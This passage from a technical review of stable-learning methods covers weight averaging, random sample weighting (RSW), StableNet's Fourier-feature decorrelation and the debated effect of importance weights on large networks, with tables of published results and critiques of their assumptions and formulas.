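For the stricter version of DWR, one can also solve directly for the non-negative weights that satisfy its linear conditions and have the smallest sum of squares, as Zubizarreta's balancing method does for a single treatment. No average of valid solutions can have a larger effective sample size than these weights. Averaging may therefore be compensating for an optimiser that stops at an arbitrary solution, but the experiments do not include the direct method for comparison.

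#### Results for averaging

The table shows mean prediction errors before and after averaging. In the first three rows, only the stable variables are strongly correlated, at 0.9. In the last two, the correlation is 0.7 within each group, and the spurious correlation is stronger.

| Setting | Least squares | DWR | SRDO | SVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rows, stable variables correlated | 0.393 | 0.600 → 0.507 | 0.405 → 0.392 | 0.376 → 0.359 |
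| 2,000 rows, stable variables correlated | 0.388 | 0.464 → 0.407 | 0.410 → 0.407 | 0.380 → 0.376 |
| 15,000 rows, stable variables correlated | 0.382 | 0.391 → 0.375 | 0.428 → 0.418 | 0.409 → 0.340 |
| 1,000 rows, both groups correlated | 0.602 | 0.861 → 0.853 | 0.488 → 0.465 | 0.706 → 0.653 |
| 2,000 rows, both groups correlated | 0.602 | 0.682 → 0.563 | 0.496 → 0.488 | 0.458 → 0.439 |

Averaging lowered the error in all fifteen comparisons, by anywhere from under 1% to 17%, but it didn't make up for having too few rows. DWR with averaging was still worse than least squares in three of the five settings, and it barely improved at 1,000 rows with both groups correlated.

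SVI with averaging had the lowest error wherever only the stable variables were correlated. One of its figures is doubtful, because the worst error printed for 2,000 rows, 0.353, is lower than the average error, 0.376. SVI without averaging did worse with 15,000 rows than with 1,000. An occasional wrong selection could cause this, and averaging the weights would make it less likely.

Averaging helped most in the non-linear simulation. With 25,000 rows and the strongest spurious correlation, it cut SRDO's error from 0.469 to 0.201. The non-linear version of SVI still had a lower error, at 0.126 without averaging and 0.121 with it.

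Yu and colleagues also tried a moving average of the weights within a single run, which hardly changed them. Averaging the regression coefficients from several runs helped more, but less than averaging the weights across runs. If every run produced the same weighted covariance matrix, averaging coefficients and averaging weights would give identical models. The difference must therefore come from weighted correlations or variances that differ between runs.

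In a test on US census data, models trained on Alabama or South Carolina predicted outcomes such as employment and travel time in the other states. Averaging improved every weighting method on all five tasks. These results support averaging for those who already plan to reweight, but they don't show whether reweighting is worthwhile.

### Random weights in place of decorrelating ones

In *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting* (2023), He, Shen and colleagues draw many random weight functions of the covariates instead of searching for weights that make the covariates independent. Their method, RSW, treats each weighted dataset as a separate environment and applies a penalty from invariant risk minimisation, which normally requires real environments.

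When the model omits a term, the best coefficient on an unstable variable may change from one set of weights to the next, and the penalty discourages the model from using covariates whose best coefficients vary. At each training step, RSW does the following:

1. Draw E new weight functions at random.
2. Compute the weighted prediction loss L_e for each of them.
3. Update the model's parameters θ and the gates M, which work as in SVI, to reduce

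$$\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\Big(L_e+\lambda\,\|\nabla_\theta L_e\circ M\|^2\Big)+\alpha\|M\|_0.$$

The gradient ∇L_e is zero when the coefficients are optimal under the e-th set of weights, so the λ term is small when one set of coefficients is nearly optimal under every set of weights. The α term penalises open gates. Drawing new weights at every step prevents the model from adapting to a few draws in which V happened to look stable.

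RSW can in principle detect dependence that DWR misses. In the eight-cell example, the best coefficient on V is 0.8 when the rare rows get 10% of the total weight and zero when they get 50%. The best coefficients on S₁ and S₂ are 1 in both cases. No single coefficient on V is best for both sets of weights, so closing V's gate lowers the penalty. For this to work, the random functions must be flexible enough to distinguish the rare cells from the common ones.

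#### What the theorem assumes

The theory covers one stable variable, S, and one unstable variable, V, both standardised, and an omitted term g(S). He and colleagues assume that the random weights leave the variances and the correlation of S and V unchanged, and that the average of S·g(S) varies less from one set of weights to another than the average of V·g(S). They conclude that the coefficient on S varies less than the coefficient on V.

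The second assumption does nearly all the work. If ρ is the fixed correlation between S and V, the two variances differ by

$$\mathrm{Var}(\beta_V)-\mathrm{Var}(\beta_S)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E_w[Vg(S)]\big)-\mathrm{Var}\big(E_w[Sg(S)]\big)}{1-\rho^2}.$$

This is positive exactly when the assumption holds. An analyst who doesn't know g(S) cannot check the assumption, and it can fail when the effect of S is strongly curved. In the earlier example with Y = S², the coefficient on S was zero under one set of weights and 0.55 under another, so RSW could misidentify S as the unstable variable.

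RSW also can't detect a covariate that the outcome influences. In the earlier example where the outcome influences V, every set of weights gives the same coefficients, so V looks perfectly stable.

#### Results for random weighting

The simulations used 1,000 training rows and ten test environments. Half the covariates were stable, and the omitted term was a small random neural network. The table gives mean squared errors, with their standard deviations across environments in brackets. EIIL infers environments from a first model's errors. The k-means column shows invariant learning with environments formed by clustering the rows on their covariates.

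| Setting | Ordinary training | DWR | SRDO | EIIL | k-means | RSW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 covariates | 0.577 (0.442) | 0.517 (0.330) | 0.594 (0.459) | 0.476 (0.084) | 0.491 (0.263) | 0.423 (0.075) |
| 10 covariates, larger omitted term | 0.775 (0.639) | 0.636 (0.445) | 0.770 (0.631) | 0.556 (0.059) | 0.525 (0.088) | 0.534 (0.072) |
| 20 covariates | 0.546 (0.391) | 0.591 (0.421) | 0.547 (0.392) | 0.549 (0.394) | 0.516 (0.170) | 0.500 (0.172) |
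| 30 covariates | 0.588 (0.491) | 0.557 (0.459) | 0.588 (0.491) | 0.415 (0.127) | 0.438 (0.135) | 0.416 (0.128) |

RSW had clearly lower errors than DWR and SRDO in every setting. With 20 and 30 covariates, SRDO performed almost exactly like ordinary training, which suggests its weights had little effect. RSW's lead over the methods that create environments in other ways was smaller. EIIL matched RSW with 30 covariates, and k-means slightly beat it with the larger omitted term. With 20 covariates, however, RSW still helped and EIIL did not.

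He and colleagues also tested a version of Coloured MNIST in which the colour depends on the digit's true class and label noise is added afterwards. Unlike the version discussed earlier, this one satisfies covariate shift. The link between colour and class reversed between training and test, and RSW classified the test images more accurately than the other methods compared. On the house-price and income data, its advantage was clearest in the worst test environment.

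Those comparisons don't include SVI or SAWA, and Yu and colleagues do not test RSW. The two sets of simulations also use different omitted terms and selection rules, so we can't tell from their error figures which method is better.

### Choosing a remedy

An analyst with environment labels and unlabelled covariates can consider DVD. Without them, the choice depends mainly on which covariates are correlated and whether the outcomes may influence the weighting. The row counts below come from the simulations and are not minimum requirements.

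| Remedy | Sample size | Covariates | Data beyond the training set | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping or a penalty on squared weights | Small enough for a few rows to dominate the fit | As many as the weighting method can handle | None | Low, apart from trying several limits |
| Balanced subsampling | Large, since only about n/w_max rows remain | A few discrete ones, or more if good weights are available | None | Lower than fitting all the rows |
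| DVD | Too small for full decorrelation | Many, in strongly correlated groups | Covariates from several labelled environments, without outcomes | Clustering plus one weighting run |
| SVI | 1,000 to 2,000 rows for linear models, 15,000 or more for non-linear ones | Strongly correlated stable variables, weakly correlated unstable ones | None, but selection uses the training outcomes | One DWR run per round, in sequence |
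| SAWA | Large enough for the underlying method to work tolerably | As for the underlying method | None | About ten weighting runs, which can run in parallel |
| RSW | 1,000 rows | 10 to 30 | None, but training uses the outcomes throughout | E weighted losses and their gradients at every step |

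## Learning weights for deep image classifiers

DWR and SRDO weight the rows of a table whose columns stay fixed. The covariates of an image classifier are features that the network learns, so they change at every training step, and there are often hundreds of them. StableNet, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2021, adapts sample weighting to learned features. It targets both linear and non-linear dependence between features and learns the weights one batch of images at a time.

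### From image to weighted loss

A network f turns each image into a representation, a list of m numbers, and a classifier g turns the representation into a probability for each class. Each of the m numbers is a covariate. In ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, m is 512.

StableNet learns a weight wᵢ for each training image and trains f and g together on the weighted loss

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(g(f(x_i)),y_i\big),$$

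where ℓ is the cross-entropy.

The method uses the measured dependence between features only to adjust the sample weights, and the network's own loss has no term that rewards independent features. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with disentanglement methods, which force a network to produce separate features and can change what those features represent. They tried such models, based on variational auto-encoders, but could not get them to outperform an ordinary ResNet-18.

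### What covariance misses and cosines detect

In an earlier example, S takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and V equals S². Their covariance is zero even though S determines V. Taking a cosine of each variable makes the dependence visible:

| S | V | √2·cos(S) | √2·cos(V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The last two columns are identical, so their correlation is 1 and their covariance is 0.094. An ordinary covariance of the transformed values has detected a non-linear relation.

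StableNet uses random functions of this kind, called random Fourier features:

$$u(x)=\sqrt2\,\cos(\omega x+\phi),\qquad \omega\sim N(0,1),\quad \phi\sim \text{Uniform}(0,2\pi).$$

The frequency ω sets how fast the function oscillates, and the phase φ shifts it sideways. The table uses ω = 1 and φ = 0. With φ = π/2, the function of S becomes −√2·sin(S), which takes the values 1.19, 0 and −1.19 and has zero covariance with any function of V. A single random function can therefore miss a dependence, so the method draws several.

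Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features in a 2007 paper. Gundersen (2019), in *Random Fourier Features*, describes the technique as a framework for approximating kernel functions, which measure how similar two values are. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Random Features for Kernel Approximation*, count random features among the most popular ways to speed up kernel methods on large problems.

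For the cosines above, the average of u(x)u(x′) over all random draws is exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the Gaussian kernel. The average squared covariance between a random function of one variable and a random function of another therefore equals the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a known measure of dependence. With this kernel, HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent.

Zhang and colleagues rejected HSIC itself because the computation it requires grows too fast with the number of images. For one pair of features and 256 images, HSIC compares every image with every other, which takes about 65,000 products. Computing the covariances between five random functions of each feature takes 25 × 256 = 6,400 products.

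### The dependence score

For two representation dimensions A and B, StableNet draws five functions u₁, …, u₅ for A and five functions v₁, …, v₅ for B. The dependence score is the sum of the 25 squared covariances:

$$I_{AB}=\sum_{p=1}^{5}\sum_{q=1}^{5}\mathrm{Cov}\big(u_p(A),v_q(B)\big)^2.$$

For S and V in the example, the score averages about 0.34 over random draws. Zhang and colleagues use five functions, following work on independence tests by Eric Strobl, Kun Zhang and Shyam Visweswaran, and note that more functions make the test more accurate.

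The weights then minimise the sum of the weighted scores over all pairs of dimensions:

$$\min_{w}\sum_{i<j}I_{ij}(w),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \frac1n\sum_i w_i=1.$$

Even if every pair of features scored zero, three features could still be jointly dependent, as in the eight-cell example. A zero score also doesn't quite prove that a pair is independent, because all 25 covariances can be zero while other functions of the two features are still correlated.

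The score also depends on the scale of the features. If S took the values −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and V were still S², each cosine would be almost a straight line over such a narrow range. The average score would fall from 0.34 to about 0.00000001, even though S would still completely determine V. An analyst applying the score to a new network should first put the features on a comparable scale, for example by standardising them.

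A representation with 512 dimensions has 130,816 pairs of dimensions and so about 3.3 million covariances. A batch has perhaps a few hundred weights, so the weights can reduce the total but can't bring every covariance to zero.

Reweighting also cannot remove all of the dependence between features. Features for a dog's muzzle and fur occur together because both belong to dogs, and a training set has few pictures of one without the other. The weights will favour unusual pictures, such as dogs with hidden faces, as well as the pictures of dogs on dry land that offset the spurious correlation between dogs and water.

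Fei, Luo and colleagues, who work on recommendation at Tencent, adapted StableNet's approach. They also learn sample weights with random Fourier features, but their weighted HSIC loss measures the dependence between irrelevant features and the target, whereas StableNet's score measures dependence only among the features.

### Two versions of the weighted covariance

Once the images have weights, the covariance in the score must take them into account. Zhang and colleagues print a formula that multiplies each feature value by its weight before subtracting the mean:

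$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i\big(w_iu(A_i)-\bar u_w\big)\big(w_iv(B_i)-\bar v_w\big),\qquad \bar u_w=\frac1n\sum_i w_iu(A_i),$$

with v̄_w defined in the same way. The standard weighted covariance subtracts the mean first and applies the weight once:

$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i\big(u(A_i)-\bar u_w\big)\big(v(B_i)-\bar v_w\big).$$

The printed version squares each weight in the product of the two features, so it generally isn't zero when the weighted features are independent. Suppose a dog feature and a water feature each equal +1 or −1 with equal chance and agree in 80% of images. As in the earlier example with 80% agreement, weights of 0.625 where they agree and 2.5 where they don't make them exactly independent. The table uses the features themselves instead of their cosines to keep the arithmetic short.

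| Weight if they agree | Weight if they disagree | Standard covariance | Printed covariance | Effective sample size for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1,000 |
| 0.833 | 1.667 | 0.33 | 0 | 900 |
| 0.625 | 2.5 | 0 | −0.94 | 640 |

The exact weights score worse than no weights at all under the printed formula. Minimising the formula gives the weights in the middle row, which leave a correlation of 0.33. With random cosines in place of the raw features, the average score is lowest at a correlation of about 0.35. In this example, minimising the printed formula removes less than half of the correlation but keeps the weights more even.

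Zhang and colleagues do not compare the two formulas, and the released code may not match the printed one. Entering two constant features and unequal weights into that code, or into a new version, shows which formula it computes. The standard formula then gives zero, whereas the printed one gives a value proportional to the variance of the weights.

### Alternating updates with a memory

In its simplest form, StableNet starts with every weight equal to one and alternates between two updates. It trains the network on the weighted loss with the weights fixed, then computes the new features of all the images and finds the weights that minimise the total dependence score.

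The second update is impractical for a large training set because every change to the network changes the features of every image. Networks train on small batches, and a single batch gives a poor estimate of the dependence between features. With 32 images, two unrelated, normally distributed features get an average score of about 0.14 by chance, and a real correlation of 0.3 would add only about 0.09. With 256 images, the chance part falls to about 0.018.

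StableNet therefore keeps a memory of earlier batches. The memory consists of k groups, each with as many rows of features and weights as a batch has images. For each batch of B images, the method stacks the memory and the new features into a table of (k + 1)B rows and computes the score on all of them. The remembered weights stay fixed, and only the B new weights change. Afterwards, it blends the new batch into each memory group:

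$$Z_{Gi}\leftarrow\alpha_iZ_{Gi}+(1-\alpha_i)Z_L,\qquad w_{Gi}\leftarrow\alpha_iw_{Gi}+(1-\alpha_i)w_L.$$

Here Z_L and w_L are the features and weights of the current batch, and Z_Gi and w_Gi are those of memory group i. A group with a large α changes slowly and reflects many past batches. One with a small α reflects mostly the latest. The whole procedure is as follows:

```text
set up the network f, the classifier g and k memory groups
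for each epoch:
    for each batch of B images x with labels y:
        Z = f(x)
        w = B weights, all equal to 1
        repeat for a fixed number of weight steps:
            Z_all = memory features stacked on Z
            w_all = memory weights stacked on w
            D = dependence score summed over all pairs of dimensions
            change w to reduce D plus a weight-decay penalty,
                keeping w non-negative with an average of 1
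        update f and g to reduce the sum of w × loss(g(f(x)), y)
        blend Z and w into each memory group
return f and g
```

The blending averages row by row, so a remembered row mixes the features of unrelated images. With α = 0.9, a row has about the same variance as an average of 19 images. Averaging preserves the linear correlation between two features, but the averages are close to normally distributed, so a purely non-linear dependence such as V = S² largely disappears from the memory. A small α avoids this, and with α = 0 the memory is the previous batch.

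Requiring the weights to average one within each batch also limits them. Suppose the ideal weights are 5 for rare images and 0.556 for common ones, as in the eight-cell example. The weights in a batch of 32 would then total 26.7 with two rare images and 44.4 with six. Each batch has to total 32, so if rare images keep nine times the weight of common ones, a rare image gets a weight of 6 in the first batch and 3.6 in the second.

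### Cost and settings

The computation for one weight step grows linearly with the number of rows and quadratically with the number of dimensions. With 256 rows and 512 dimensions, computing the covariances takes about 840 million multiplications per step, and halving the number of dimensions cuts this to about a quarter. With the memory, the method stores about kB rows instead of rows for all N training images.

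| | PACS and VLCS | NICO | MNIST-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet | ResNet-18, random start | Four convolutional layers |
| Units before the classifier | 512 | 512 | 16 |
| Epochs | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Epoch at which the rate falls to a tenth | 24 | 30 | 20 |
| Weight decay for the network | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

For the sample weights, Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 3.0 and a weight-decay penalty of 0.3 unless they noted otherwise. They do not state the batch size, the number of memory groups, the values of α or the number of weight steps, so the paper alone is not enough to reproduce the experiments.

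Zhang and colleagues warn in the documentation of their code repository, *StableNet*, that three settings, lrbl, epochb and lambdap, need careful tuning. Judging by their names, these are probably the learning rate for the weights, the number of weight steps and the strength of the penalty. The best values can vary with the task, software, hardware and random seed.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar styles and contexts

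PACS contains seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS contains five kinds of object from four collections of photographs. Zhang and colleagues trained on three styles or collections and tested on the fourth. In the unbalanced setting, one of the three supplied most of the training images. For example, when they tested on sketches with a training ratio of 5:1:1, they used 2,048 paintings, 405 cartoons and 405 photographs for training.

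NICO has 19 kinds of object, each in ten contexts such as "on grass" or "running". Zhang and colleagues trained on eight contexts for each kind, one of them dominant, and tested on the other two.

The table shows average accuracies over three runs. JiGen also trains the network to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the images. During training, RSC suppresses the features that the network relies on most. DG-MMLD groups images into styles by clustering. None of these methods needs style labels.

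| Test | Plain ResNet-18 | StableNet | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, 5:1:1 | 72.93 | 79.66 | 76.06 (RSC) |
| PACS, 3:1:1 | 78.07 | 82.44 | 81.20 (RSC) |
| PACS, 2:1:1 | 75.52 | 80.42 | 78.34 (RSC) |
| PACS, balanced | 79.90 | 84.69 | 85.15 (RSC) |
| VLCS, 5:1:1 | 61.54 | 67.99 | 64.54 (JiGen) |
| VLCS, 3:1:1 | 65.24 | 68.64 | 65.94 (JiGen) |
| VLCS, 2:1:1 | 66.84 | 70.61 | 68.89 (JiGen) |
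| VLCS, balanced | 72.48 | 77.65 | 76.18 (DG-MMLD) |
| NICO, unbalanced and flexible, 5:1:1 | 51.71 | 59.76 | 57.59 (RSC) |

StableNet improved on the plain network by 3.4 to 8.1 percentage points. On balanced PACS, it was 0.46 points behind RSC. Zhang and colleagues took the competitors' figures for that test from the original papers and did not rerun the methods, so this small gap is weak evidence that RSC is better.

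Some individual results differ from the pattern in the averages. At 3:1:1, RSC was 5.3 points more accurate than StableNet on paintings and 1.7 points more accurate on the photographs from Pascal, one of the VLCS collections. The paper's text nevertheless ranks StableNet first on every VLCS collection at that ratio.

A larger concern is that the results have no measure of spread. When the PACS ratio changed from 3:1:1 to 2:1:1, the dominant style kept the same images and the other two gained some. The plain network lost 2.6 points and StableNet lost 2.0, although more varied data should help. Chance differences between training sets may therefore be about half as large as StableNet's gains. Comparisons within a row are safer because the methods shared the same images.

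The released models also suggest that accuracy varies between runs. The repository lists ten accuracies for the 5:1:1 tests, each 0.1 to 2.0 points higher than the corresponding three-run average in the paper. This difference would make sense if the researchers had released their best runs.

It is also unclear why StableNet helps in the unbalanced setting. Every style there has the same class proportions, so knowing that a picture is a cartoon doesn't help predict its class. The gain therefore can't come from removing a correlation between style and label, although narrower features of a style may still be correlated with particular objects. The test style is also missing from the training data, so the positivity condition in the theory fails.

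The "flexible" setting is closer to the problem that motivates stable learning, because the dominant style differs from class to class. On PACS at 5:1:1, for example, the training set had 350 cartoons, 70 paintings and 70 photographs of dogs, while its giraffe images were mostly photographs. The test images for both classes were sketches. StableNet reached 45.14% accuracy, compared with 39.02% for the plain network.

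When the three training styles of each class were equally common, the figures were 57.41% and 44.15%. DG-MMLD came close to StableNet, with 57.07%.

Focal loss, which gives more influence to images that the network currently classifies badly, scored 76.09 on PACS and 59.92 on VLCS at 3:1:1, worse than the plain network on both. This counts against the simpler explanation that any method which emphasises unusual images would do as well.

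Zhang and colleagues left out CNBB, the method NICO's creators proposed for that dataset, because they could not get reasonable results from it with ResNet-18. All of these figures come from StableNet's developers, so independent benchmarks matter too.

### Digits on misleading backgrounds

MNIST-M shows handwritten digits on patches cut from 200 photographs, and experimenters can choose the backgrounds to control the strength of the spurious correlation between background and digit. Zhang and colleagues gave each digit a dominant background in training. At test time that background appeared behind a different digit, so a network that had learned to associate backgrounds with digits would make systematic mistakes.

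| Share of the dominant background in training | Plain network | StableNet | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random backgrounds | 96.93 | 97.35 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 93.76 | 95.33 | 1.57 |
| 60% | 91.93 | 93.49 | 1.56 |
| 70% | 88.13 | 91.24 | 3.11 |
| 80% | 81.48 | 87.04 | 5.56 |
| 90% | 68.43 | 75.69 | 7.26 |
| 95% | 66.11 | 75.46 | 9.35 |

On MNIST-M, StableNet's advantage grew almost steadily with the share of the dominant background, as expected if the weights counteract the spurious correlation. This trend makes MNIST-M better evidence for the mechanism than the PACS tests. StableNet was the most accurate method at every level except 80%, where DG-MMLD reached 88.44%.

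Even with the weights, however, StableNet was still about 22 points less accurate at 95% than with random backgrounds. Its task was also easier here than with ResNet-18, because 16 dimensions have only 120 pairs, so the total score contains 3,000 covariances instead of 3.3 million.

### Removing parts of the method

Zhang and colleagues tested variants of StableNet on NICO. One variant omitted the random Fourier features, so its score measured only linear correlation, as in DWR. It was less accurate than the full method, and they conclude from this that non-linear dependence between image features is common and harmful.

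Using more random functions makes the test of independence stricter but takes more computation. Computing the score on a random subset of the dimensions reduces the computation, because 30% of the dimensions form only about 9% of the pairs.

They also compared memories of different sizes. With no memory, the weights depended on one batch at a time, and accuracy varied noticeably. A larger memory raised accuracy slightly and made it much more consistent.

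These tests do not isolate the effect of matching each weight to its image. One could isolate it by randomly shuffling the learned weights within each batch during training. This would preserve the weights' spread and effective sample size but remove their connection with the features. If accuracy stayed the same, the gain would have to come from something other than decorrelation, such as the noise that uneven weights add to training. It is a separate question whether weights change what a very large network learns.

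### Saliency maps

The paper opens with saliency maps of dogs in water. A saliency map shows how strongly a small change in each pixel would change the score for a class. Zhang and colleagues smoothed the maps by averaging them over several copies of each image with random noise added. The plain network's maps highlighted both the dog and the water, while StableNet's highlighted mostly the dog.

Such maps can reveal unexpected behavior in a trained network. JiGen's maps, for instance, had bright lines along the borders of the jigsaw pieces it had trained on. For the images shown, the maps are also consistent with the claim that StableNet uses the background less.

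The network may still use a background that is dark on the map, because the map shows only the effect of small changes. Suppose the score for "dog" equals the strength of the dog feature plus that of the water feature, with the water's contribution capped at 1. In a picture where the water feature has a strength of 3, small changes to it don't affect the score, so the water is dark on the map. Removing the water would still lower the score by 1.

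A more direct check is to paste the same dogs onto water, grass and sand and count how often the predicted class changes. This gives an error rate that an analyst can compare between networks, which a handful of maps does not.

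## Whether the weights change what a large network learns

A network with enough parameters can fit every training image, including those with very small weights. Once it does, there is no error left for extra weight on an image of a dog on dry land to correct. Some researchers therefore doubt that sample weights have any lasting effect on large networks. This objection is older than StableNet and applies to any weighted loss. Figures without a named source are direct calculations.

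### Why the weights can drop out

For squared error, a model that fits all examples exactly has a weighted loss of zero whatever the weights. Many parameter values may give an exact fit, and the training algorithm determines which ones the model reaches. In a linear model with more covariates than examples, gradient descent from zero only adds multiples of the examples' covariate vectors to the coefficients. Only one exact fit is a sum of such multiples, so training reaches the same fit with or without weights.

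Classifiers usually minimise a logistic loss, which never quite reaches zero. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let an example's margin m be y times the model's score, so that a positive margin means a correct classification. The loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), is close to e⁻ᵐ when m is large. If a linear model classifies every training example correctly, larger coefficients always lower the loss, so gradient descent makes them grow without limit. With the coefficients multiplied by c, an example with weight w contributes about

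$$w\,e^{-cm}=e^{-c\,(m-\ln(w)/c)}.$$

A weight of w has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln(w)/c. Giving one example nine times the weight of another shifts their relative margins by 2.2 when c is 1, but by only 0.022 when c is 100.

Eventually, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss. The model approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose smallest margin is as large as possible for coefficients of a given overall size. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, take this result from 2017 work by Daniel Soudry and colleagues. The maximum-margin classifier depends on where the training examples lie, not on their weights.

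A calculation with 100 training images shows how this limit can preserve a spurious correlation. An animal feature S is 0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats, and a background feature V is 1 for water and −1 for land. In 90 images, the dogs are in water and the cats on land. In the other 10, the dogs are on land and the cats in water. To represent a large network's ability to memorise single images, each image also has a private feature, which is 9.5 for that image and zero for every other.

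The maximum-margin classifier has a coefficient of 0.31 on S and 0.36 on V. It classifies all 100 training images correctly because the private features compensate for the misleading backgrounds. A new dog on land has no such feature, so its score is 0.5 × 0.31 − 0.36, or about −0.2, and the classifier labels it a cat. Any positive weights lead to the same result. But discarding 80 of the 90 common images reduces the coefficient on V to zero, and the classifier then labels the new dog correctly.

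### What experiments and theory found

Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images. They weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs, with nine random starts for each ratio. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network called dogs. After many epochs, this share had no clear relation to the weights. Flipping 5% of the training labels made little difference, because the network could still fit all the labels.

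Predictions for individual images were also similar across the 17 weightings, agreeing on 82% of images on average. Networks trained with the same sample weights but different random starts agreed on 78%. The 82% figure comes from majority votes over nine runs, which remove some random variation, so the comparison somewhat understates the effect of the weights.

Subsampling one class changed the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the change. The weights kept some influence when the network was trained with an L2 penalty on its parameters (weight decay) or with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs during training. Dropout, which randomly switches off units, did not preserve their influence. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of the weights under an L2 penalty depends on the strength of an apparently unrelated term, and that there is no principle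 for choosing that strength.

Their weights corrected for class proportions, not for dependence between features. In 2020, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues studied spurious correlations, using birds on typical and untypical backgrounds and portraits in which hair colour was correlated with gender. When they gave rare combinations more weight, enlarging the model beyond the size needed to fit the training data increased its error on the worst-affected group. Subsampling the common groups worked better. Their explanation, which resembles the calculation above, is that a large model relies on the spurious feature for most images and memorises the exceptions.

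Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out how quickly the weights lose their influence. For a linear model that can separate the classes, they bound its distance from the maximum-margin direction by a constant times

$$\frac{\log n+D_{KL}(p^*\|w)+M}{\gamma^*\log t},$$

where t is the number of training steps, γ* is the largest possible margin and every weight lies between 1/M and M. The Kullback–Leibler term compares the weights with p*, the importance of each example to the maximum-margin classifier. The weights therefore affect how fast the model approaches the limit but not the limit itself. Progress can be extremely slow, because halving the bound means squaring the number of steps, for instance from 1,000 to a million. If the classes are not separable, the weights permanently influence part of the solution.

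For non-linear networks, Xu, Ye and Ruan prove that the smallest margin, relative to the size of the parameters, approaches its maximum as the L2 penalty goes to zero. The proof assumes that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. It covers only the size of the margin, and two networks with the same margin on the training images can classify new images differently.

In 2022, Runtian Zhai and colleagues extended the objection to weights that change during training but eventually settle. They proved that, for linear models and very wide networks, such weights lead to almost the same solution as equal weights. Adding an L2 penalty could change this only if the penalty was strong enough to prevent a close fit to the training data.

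*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) still similarly reports that the influence of the weights fades and that regularisation restores part of it, by an amount that depends on unrelated settings. None of these experiments or theorems uses weights that a method keeps relearning to decorrelate a changing representation.

### How training can preserve the effect

Practitioners rarely train for long enough to reach the limit. Byrd and Lipton also used class weights when fine-tuning BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, although researchers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. StableNet's image networks trained for 30 or 60 epochs.

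In the 100-image example, the first gradient step from zero sets the coefficients on S and V in the ratio 50:80 without weights, and 50:0 if the weights give the common and reversed images equal totals. After that step, the unweighted model would classify a new dog on land as a cat, while the weighted model would classify it as a dog. Longer training would eventually remove this difference, so the stopping time becomes part of the method.

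Weight decay stops the parameters from growing without limit, so the term ln(w)/c does not vanish. StableNet's weight decay was similar to the 0.001 that Byrd and Lipton used, and ResNet-18 normally includes batch normalisation. StableNet's image networks therefore had two of the features that preserved an effect of the sample weights in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Xu, Ye and Ruan caution that a strong penalty also changes the margin, so preserving the influence of the sample weights does not guarantee better predictions.

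StableNet's weights can also be zero, whereas the theorem requires every weight to be at least 1/M. A weight of zero removes an image from the loss, as subsampling does. Counting the weights that reach zero, and checking whether they stay there across epochs, would show how much this exception matters.

A different loss function could make the sample weights' influence permanent. The argument for the maximum-margin limit requires a loss with an exponential tail, meaning that it falls roughly like e⁻ᵐ when the margin m is large. With a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/m, doubling all the coefficients halves every example's contribution to the loss, so the examples' relative influence stays the same.

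The usual weights may still be too weak under such a loss. In the 100-image example with the loss 1/m, the classifier recognises a new dog on land only if its coefficient on V is less than half its coefficient on S. Without weights, the coefficient on V is 1.28 times the coefficient on S. Giving each reversed image nine times the weight of a common one, which balances the two groups, lowers this ratio to 0.89. To lower it to one half, each reversed image would need about 49 times the weight of a common one. StableNet uses cross-entropy, which has an exponential tail, so switching to a loss like 1/m would change the method.

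The sample weights could also have a lasting effect by changing StableNet's representation. The proofs for linear models assume fixed features, and those for very wide networks cover cases where the features hardly change. In StableNet, however, the weights influence which features the network learns. If early weighting doubled the size of the animal feature in the example, from 0.5 to 1, the maximum-margin coefficients would become 0.42 on S and 0.24 on V. The classifier would then recognise the new dog, even if training later continued without weights.

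This mechanism is plausible but unproven. A researcher could test it by freezing the features after weighted training and refitting the last layer without sample weights. If the advantage on unfamiliar images remained, the sample weights would have changed the representation and not just the final classifier.

### Dimensions that mix object and background

Even if the weights have a lasting effect, decorrelating the dimensions of a learned representation may not separate stable features from unstable ones. The theory treats each covariate as either stable or unstable, but a single learned dimension can respond to both the dog and the water in an image.

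Suppose a dog feature D and a water feature W are jointly normal, each with variance one, and have a correlation of 0.8. A network might store them as

$$Z_1=\frac{D+W}{\sqrt2},\qquad Z_2=\frac{D-W}{\sqrt2}.$$

The covariance of Z₁ and Z₂ is zero because it equals half the difference between the variances of D and W, which are equal. Since the features are jointly normal, Z₁ and Z₂ are also independent. StableNet's dependence score would then be zero apart from sampling noise, leaving no dependence for the weights to remove. The last layer can still add and subtract the two dimensions, so it can rely on water exactly as much as before.

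The score therefore depends on the coordinates in which the network stores its information. A rotation can always make jointly normal features independent, however strong the spurious correlation. Real image features are not exactly normal, and the final features of a ResNet cannot be negative, which limits the possible rotations. Neither fact ensures that a dimension represents only the object or only its background.

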